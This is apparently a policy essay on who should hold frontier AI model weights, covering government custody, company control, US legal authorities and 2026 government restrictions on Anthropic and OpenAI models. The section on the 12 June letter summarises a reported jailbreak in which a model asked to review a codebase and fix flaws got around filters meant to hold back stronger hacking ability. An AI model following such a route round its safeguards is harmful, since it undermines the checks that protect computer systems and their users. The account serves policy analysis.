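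A government could help protect the weights without holding them. It could share intelligence about attackers, vet a company's employees or guard its data centres. RAND's finding supports all of these measures at least as well as it supports government custody. A government custodian would also have trouble finding staff. By some measures, nearly half of the top researchers come from China, and many might not pass a background check. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a start-up rather than live in rural North Dakota.

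A single project would also give rivals a single target, and AI Frontiers argues that they would see almost any effort to infiltrate or disrupt it as justified. Harris and Harris expect its data centre to attract sabotage and even military attack, so they want it far from cities. But they argue that a private company close to building superintelligence would attract the same attention and have much weaker defences.

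Storing the weights at a government site could improve security if that site replaced several badly protected ones. But a thief who broke into it would get the best models of every participating company, rather than just one company's. If companies deposited a copy and kept their own, the government site would be an additional target for thieves.

Sella Nevo, RAND's lead author, also pointed out that there is no way to connect a model to the internet and be certain that nobody can extract its weights. A government that let customers use the models would face the same problem as a company. It would have an advantage only if it kept the most dangerous models offline, which a company with investors may be less willing to do.

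### When the government is the danger

Keeping weights from foreign spies does little good if the custodian's own leaders misuse them. Government custody would replace company insiders with government insiders, who may also command an army.

MacAskill's answer is to involve several states. He argues that each would fear losing power to the others and so demand checks on them. He adds that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the typical leader in a coalition of democracies is less likely to want this than one picked at random. His rule on decryption would be a serious obstacle to a coup in Washington, because a President who controlled every American agency would still need five foreign governments to unlock a stored model.

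It would be less effective against gradual pressure. All eight partners have close ties to the US, which would also host half the computers and could block any change. An American government could ask for one exception at a time, as the Joint Chiefs did with the atomic stockpile. A partner that depended on American protection might find each request hard to refuse. MacAskill also lists disadvantages of an international project compared with an American one, including more bureaucracy and more people who could leak the weights.

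A government could instead divide custody among its own agencies. One might hold the encrypted weights and another the key, with Hastings-Woodhouse's auditors monitoring both. This would protect against a corrupt official or an ambitious agency head. But unless the law protected their leaders from dismissal, both agencies would answer to the same President, as the two holders of the Clipper keys did.

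The third answer is to require the legislature's consent. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create her board, which would make the board harder for a President to abolish. A law could also require Congress to approve any transfer of weights to the armed forces or any change in the release conditions. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had no such requirement, and Presidents moved nearly the whole nuclear stockpile without a vote in Congress.

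Legislators are slow, and those who wanted the weights would call for an exception in emergencies. Legislators also cannot vote on uses they are not told about. Congress can exert control through its annual budget as well, but Harris and Harris recommend funds that do not expire at the end of each year, so that a budget dispute could not freeze the project. They acknowledge that Congress gives up some of its power when it grants money this way. The request is reasonable for a project in a race, but similar concessions to readiness weakened civilian custody of nuclear weapons.

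### Leaving the weights with companies

Some people would rather governments not hold the weights. In Nick Bostrom's *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, companies would continue to develop AI under government regulation, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of AI, compares this with models based on the Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat, and thinks it is more practical than any of them, particularly if AGI arrives soon.

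He says part of its appeal is a "dual veto structure", in which the company and its home government must both agree to a plan, whereas a government project needs only the government's support. He accepts that company executives may abuse their positions, but points out that officials do so too, and asks for a reason to think that companies are worse.

The company's veto is stronger than the government's. Because the company has the weights, it can refuse a government request by doing nothing, and the government then has to coerce it. To stop the company, the government first has to find out what it is doing. Key custody could correct this imbalance, because the model would not run without the government's key, and the company could remain private with shareholders everywhere. Bostrom does not propose key custody, and it would make his governance model less attractive to the companies whose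 cooperation he hopes for.

One reader, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, objected that Bostrom's model would legitimise enormous fortunes for founders and early investors who had made the world less safe. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the existing rules, but that governments could tax the largest gains. He suggested, for example, an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion. He said tax rates approaching 100% would amount to confiscation and would no longer fit his model.

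Bostrom recommends the model partly because it needs no huge government budget and suits existing companies and investors. Another reader pointed out that these advantages would shrink if safety required expensive and unwelcome regulation. Bostrom replied that companies would still prefer government investment to nationalisation, which is probably true but does not show that the regulation would be strict enough.

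MacAskill, who proposed the most detailed plan for government custody, also takes private development seriously as an alternative. His main worries about an international project, compared with well-regulated companies, are that it is unfamiliar, could make poor decisions and could concentrate power. For now, leaving the weights with a regulated company has a practical advantage over the other arrangements because nobody has to move them or build a new institution to hold them. Its weakness is that regulators must detect misuse by people who already have everything they need to commit it.

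### Could the US government demand a deposit?

The American government would need a legal basis to obtain a copy of a model's weights without creating a national project. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues surveyed the powers it already had. They concluded that a complete licensing system for frontier models would require new legislation, though several existing powers could contribute to it.

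The most relevant law is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War to direct industry towards national defence. Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". In a 2023 order, President Biden used the Act to require companies to report who owned and possessed the weights of powerful models and how they protected them, but he did not demand the weights themselves. President Trump has since revoked that order. Model weights are literally information, but agencies have mostly used section 705 to survey particular industries, and demanding a company's most valuable file would go far beyond that.

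Title I of the Act has more force. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that it gives the government two powers. The government can put its own orders ahead of other customers', which agencies do regularly. It can also make a company accept a contract, or allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the President thinks necessary. The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, apart from a few episodes such as the coronavirus pandemic, so courts have had few chances to define its limits.

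Rozenshtein was writing about a threat by Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, to make Anthropic supply its Claude models on the Pentagon's terms. He argues that much depends on whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one. The Act does not clearly authorise the government to demand something a company does not normally make, and by default the regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply. Removing contractual restrictions might leave the product the same, but retraining the model to remove its safeguards would look much more like making a new product.

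A demand for weights falls between these. The weights already exist, so the company would not have to create anything. But a developer that sells only access to its model could argue that it has never offered the weights to the government, and that handing them over is a different service from answering requests. The government could reply that the allocation power covers "materials" and lets the President set the conditions. Its case would probably be stronger for a sealed deposit that officials could open only in a defined emergency than for an unrestricted copy. Neither outcome is certain, particularly since the Supreme Court has become sceptical of agencies that find sweeping powers in vague laws.

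A company that received an order would most likely comply under protest, because refusing can be a crime, and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. Courts can sometimes do this within days, but that might be too late if the company had already sent the weights. The Act was due to expire at the end of September 2026, so any later order depends on Congress having renewed it.

The government may not need to issue an order. James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein quotes, observes that having a power available can be enough to get results by consultation. Lawfare reported that Hegseth apparently dropped his threat within days in favour of other pressure.

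Bullock and his co-authors list other routes. A 1934 communications law might let the President seize or shut down computers in a national emergency, though they think he is unlikely to use it. Export rules can stop a company from sending weights abroad but would not make it deposit them at home. The gentlest method is a condition in a federal contract. An agency could refuse to buy from a developer that would not deposit its weights, as a hospital can insist on source-code escrow before buying software. This would bind only companies that wanted the contract, and they could negotiate the release conditions.

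A government that compelled developers to deposit their weights might have to pay them. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that this can apply to trade secrets, but not to data a company submitted voluntarily to get a licence, knowing in advance how the government might use it. A law that made deposit a condition of a licence to sell future models might therefore cost the government less than a sudden order to hand over the weights of existing ones.

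The amount would depend heavily on the arrangement. A developer that deposited a copy would keep its business and mainly bear the risk of a leak. Under exclusive custody, it could lose control of the business entirely. Training cost would then be a poor measure of its loss, because a successful model can be worth far more than it cost to make.

Free speech is the other constitutional question. The Supreme Court recognised in 2024 that some decisions about how algorithms select content are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far this extends. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that AI output is speech, and that the alternative is to let the government decide what models may produce. Alexander Tsesis, a law professor at Florida State University, emphasises that language models lack the consciousness and intentions of human speakers. His abstract, which appears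 in Legal Theory Blog's *Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech* (2026), treats this difference as important to whether the First Amendment covers their output at all.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless. A requirement to deposit a sealed copy would be fairly easy to defend under the First Amendment, because the developer could still publish and sell whatever it liked. But if courts accept that a model's answers are speech, a government that had exclusive custody of the weights and refused to let the model run would be deciding in advance what the developer could say with it.

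## American government control of access to frontier models in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration gained considerable control over who could use the strongest American models, apparently without taking any developer's weights. It arranged to test new models before release, ordered a suspension that led Anthropic to withdraw two products, and asked OpenAI to hold back another. Congress had passed no law for this purpose, so officials relied on agreements, requests and an export statute.

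### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The year's first dispute was over the terms of a contract to provide Claude on classified systems. Anthropic wanted to bar the government from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose targets without a person, and that AI could combine scattered, lawfully collected data into a detailed picture of anybody's life. The Defense Department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. It said that it had no interest in either use, that the law already set the limits, and that a supplier should not be able to veto military operations.

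The department has a point about accountability, since voters can remove the officials who direct the armed forces but not a company's directors. But legislators wrote much of surveillance law before anyone could search so much data so cheaply, so "lawful" may cover more than they would have allowed.

After Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but did not, the department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage. Anthropic sued. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, notes that OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

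The government also drafted contract terms that would give it an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI for any lawful purpose. An agency that relies on a model has good reason to want such a licence, because without it the supplier could withdraw the model in the middle of an operation. But the licence would also remove the supplier's main sanction against a customer that broke the agreed limits.

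An irrevocable licence gives the government the right to use a model but not custody of its weights. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can still switch it off, and the government would then have to go to court. The right would be irrevocable in practice only if the government, or a contractor it controlled, had a working copy of the weights.

### Testing by agreement

The government had already been testing new models under agreements that gave NIST access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results.

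On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It cites the President's general powers and no particular statute. It told several agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary arrangement with three parts:

- A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
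- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government then work together to choose those partners.

The only criterion is a model's ability to attack and defend computer systems. The threshold is classified. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was then in litigation with Anthropic.

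The order provides no appeal and creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer that disagrees with the NSA can in principle decline to take part, but an outside company that fails to become a trusted partner has no such option. The order says it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Three days later, the President signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to give their staff wide use of the most advanced models. The government would help decide who else got a new model while also being a customer for it. The Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

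### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a letter from the government ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company disabled both models for every customer, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

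Anthropic chose a complete shutdown to be sure of complying. A company that cannot tell which of its users are American has little alternative. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised developers to consider whether they needed controls based on nationality.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to bypass its safeguards. According to the company, the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It added that the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards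 before the launch.

This is one side's account, and the government did not publish its own. It may have had a good reason, since describing a jailbreak shows other people how to use it. Its concern is also understandable because only filters separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, so a general way around them would have given everyone access to something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that no tester had yet found a general method, and that no developer could release a frontier model if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall.

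The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis either. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. The Act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually naming particular buyers, but had never used one to cover every foreigner in the world.

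*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes a different justification: concern about "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. That phrase resembles wording in another section of the same Act, so the department may have relied on more than one provision. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which would explain how the letter could apply to Anthropic's staff.

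Anthropic had few ways to appeal. The Act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary judicial review of government agencies, so the company would probably have had to argue in court that the Commerce Department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. If the letter imposed a licence requirement, Anthropic could have applied for licences, but the department would have ruled on those applications too.

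Anthropic negotiated instead, and the government restored access after weeks of talks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the AI company leaders who met President Trump and European leaders at the G7 summit in France in mid-June. Trump said afterwards that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. RUSI reports that the White House and the company were working on a way to assess how serious a model's flaws are.

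### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

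OpenAI did not cite any law, and neither it nor the government explained what the model had to do to qualify for general release. OpenAI had agreed to a request, so there was no government decision to appeal. The Center for American Progress argues that the company must have had Anthropic's treatment in mind. This is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, and OpenAI could also have agreed because it wanted government business or shared the concern about hacking.

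Anthropic and OpenAI already limited their strongest hacking models to chosen partners, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a programme called Daybreak. In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government would now have to approve the partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* summarises the report and connects the change to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House had launched that week for companies and agencies to share information about software vulnerabilities. According to one of CNBC's sources, Gold Eagle would also have the White House decide which companies could use new models.

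A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary. Approving a list of partners is different from approving a release, so the denial does not settle whether the government approves partners. The executive order partly supports both accounts. It calls for a clearinghouse and says developers may "collaborate" with the government to select trusted partners, but it does not give the government a veto over the list. If CNBC's sources were right, the practice had gone beyond the order's text within about six weeks. Neither the order nor the reporting describes a way for a rejected partner to challenge the decision.

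The controls put American companies at a disadvantage. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open model that matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, wrote that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules". One benchmark does not establish that the models were equally good at hacking, the ability that worried the government. But limits on American models protect computer systems only until attackers can get similar models elsewhere.

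### The framework that stayed secret

The White House finished the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August but refused to disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes some of the terms. Companies can voluntarily submit closed models, meaning those whose weights they have not published, and the government reviews them on agreed security terms. The document states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the arrangement depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

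On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations, including the Center for American Progress and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, asked the President to publish the framework. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security, but objected that it had given itself power to deny or restrict public access to models under rules the public could not read. They also argued that secrecy favoured the largest companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the big developers had read the framework while most open-source developers had not.

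The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who could see it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters, for example, to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Developers that have read the framework may know the criteria and whether they can appeal, but outsiders know only that the government calls the process voluntary.

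### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The Accord contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December the White House published a timetable after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

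- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The pledges are voluntary, so they need no legal basis and give nobody a right to appeal. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor may find things that a company's own staff would not report, which would be an improvement on internal checks alone. But the company hires the auditor, and the auditor has no power to stop a model from running. Amazon and Microsoft, whose clouds also run Claude, are not among the six signatories.

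### Where the weights stayed

No published document requires developers to deposit weights with anyone, and no reporting mentions such a requirement. The executive order does not use the word "weights". It asks developers to give the government "access", which could mean anything from an account on the company's servers to a copy of the files. It also calls for protecting intellectual property and guarding against insider threats, so its drafters expected officials to handle something sensitive. The unpublished framework may define access more precisely, and outsiders cannot rule out that it includes a clause about weights.

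| Measure | Legal basis | Public criteria | Way to appeal | Deposit of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | President's general powers | Cyber ability above a classified threshold | None | No |
| Letter of 12 June | Probably the 2018 export control law | None | Very limited | None reported |
| Request about GPT-5.6 | None cited | None | OpenAI could refuse | None reported |
| Approval of partner lists | Executive order, at most | None | None known | None reported |
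| August framework | Executive order | Secret | Unknown | None reported |
| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge | Companies' own standards | Not applicable | None in the published timetable |

The government got Fable 5 withdrawn without having custody of its weights. Anthropic could cut customers off the same day because they reached the model through servers, and it obeyed the order despite disagreeing with it. If Anthropic had refused, the government could have punished the company, but the model would have kept running until somebody physically or legally forced a shutdown. Such an order would do little about an open model, because no single company can switch it off.

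The June letter restricted foreigners' access, and Anthropic responded by cutting off all its customers, but its American executives and engineers could still use the models. The 30-day preview adds government officials to the few people who have early access to a new model. At least for a while, these measures widen the gap in access that worried Forethought. There may be good security reasons to accept this, but a custodian meant to restrain a developer's leaders would have to control use inside the company, which the government's measures mostly did not restrict.

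The terms also changed quickly. On 2 June the President disclaimed any licensing requirement, ten days later the Commerce Department forced two models off the market, and within weeks the government let them return. Officials could do this because no statute fixed the terms, much as section 6 of the 1946 Act had let Presidents move atomic bombs by letter. Such speed is useful if a model is dangerous, but it is a problem for a hospital or bank that has built its software on the model and loses access on a Friday evening. A custodian holding the weights would be no more predictable if it took its instructions from the same officials.

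### Proposals to divide the power

Few of the critics think the government should have no power over releases. In its statement on the June letter, Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects to one person having the power without published rules. It suggests that a President could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democrats. It wants Congress to give the President a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, review by the courts and possibly a congressional override.

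The override would be the weakest of these checks if Congress had to pass a law each time, because the President could veto the law. Congress could instead make every restriction expire on a set date unless legislators voted to continue it. The President would then need their support to keep a restriction in place, but they would have to judge technical evidence at short notice.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* relies on the courts and describes the procedure in more detail. Only senior officials in offices named by statute, advised by technical staff, could issue an emergency order. The order could stop a model's development, internal use or release. It would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force during an expedited review, but would lapse if the court did not rule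 within a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

Under that procedure, the letter of 12 June would have expired on the evening of Monday 15 June unless the government had gone to court. In court, officials would have had to show a judge their evidence about the jailbreak. They would probably have lost if it showed no more than Anthropic described. A judge could have considered more serious evidence without the public learning how the jailbreak worked.

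ARI would also divide inspections between the government and private inspectors. Government examiners would test models and check safety practices at each large developer, much as the Federal Reserve permanently supervises the biggest banks. If enough competent private inspectors emerged, the government could accredit them to share the work. At first, each developer would choose one for each type of risk, to work alongside the government's examiners. Later, the government would assign a second private inspector to each, so that a developer could not pick only lenient ones. The government would always do some examinations itself, and only it could impose penalties. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

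RUSI favors common standards across the industry because companies that negotiate one at a time are easy to pressure. A developer that the government has just called a supply chain risk, for example, cannot easily refuse a "voluntary" request. RUSI contrasts the American order with the European Union's AI Act, which gives the EU's AI Office published powers to demand information and to evaluate models, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. However, RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

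Of these proposals, ARI's comes closest to restraining a developer's own leaders, because its emergency orders could forbid the company from using a model internally. But the company would still have working weights, so enforcement would depend on the examiners noticing if someone ignored an order.
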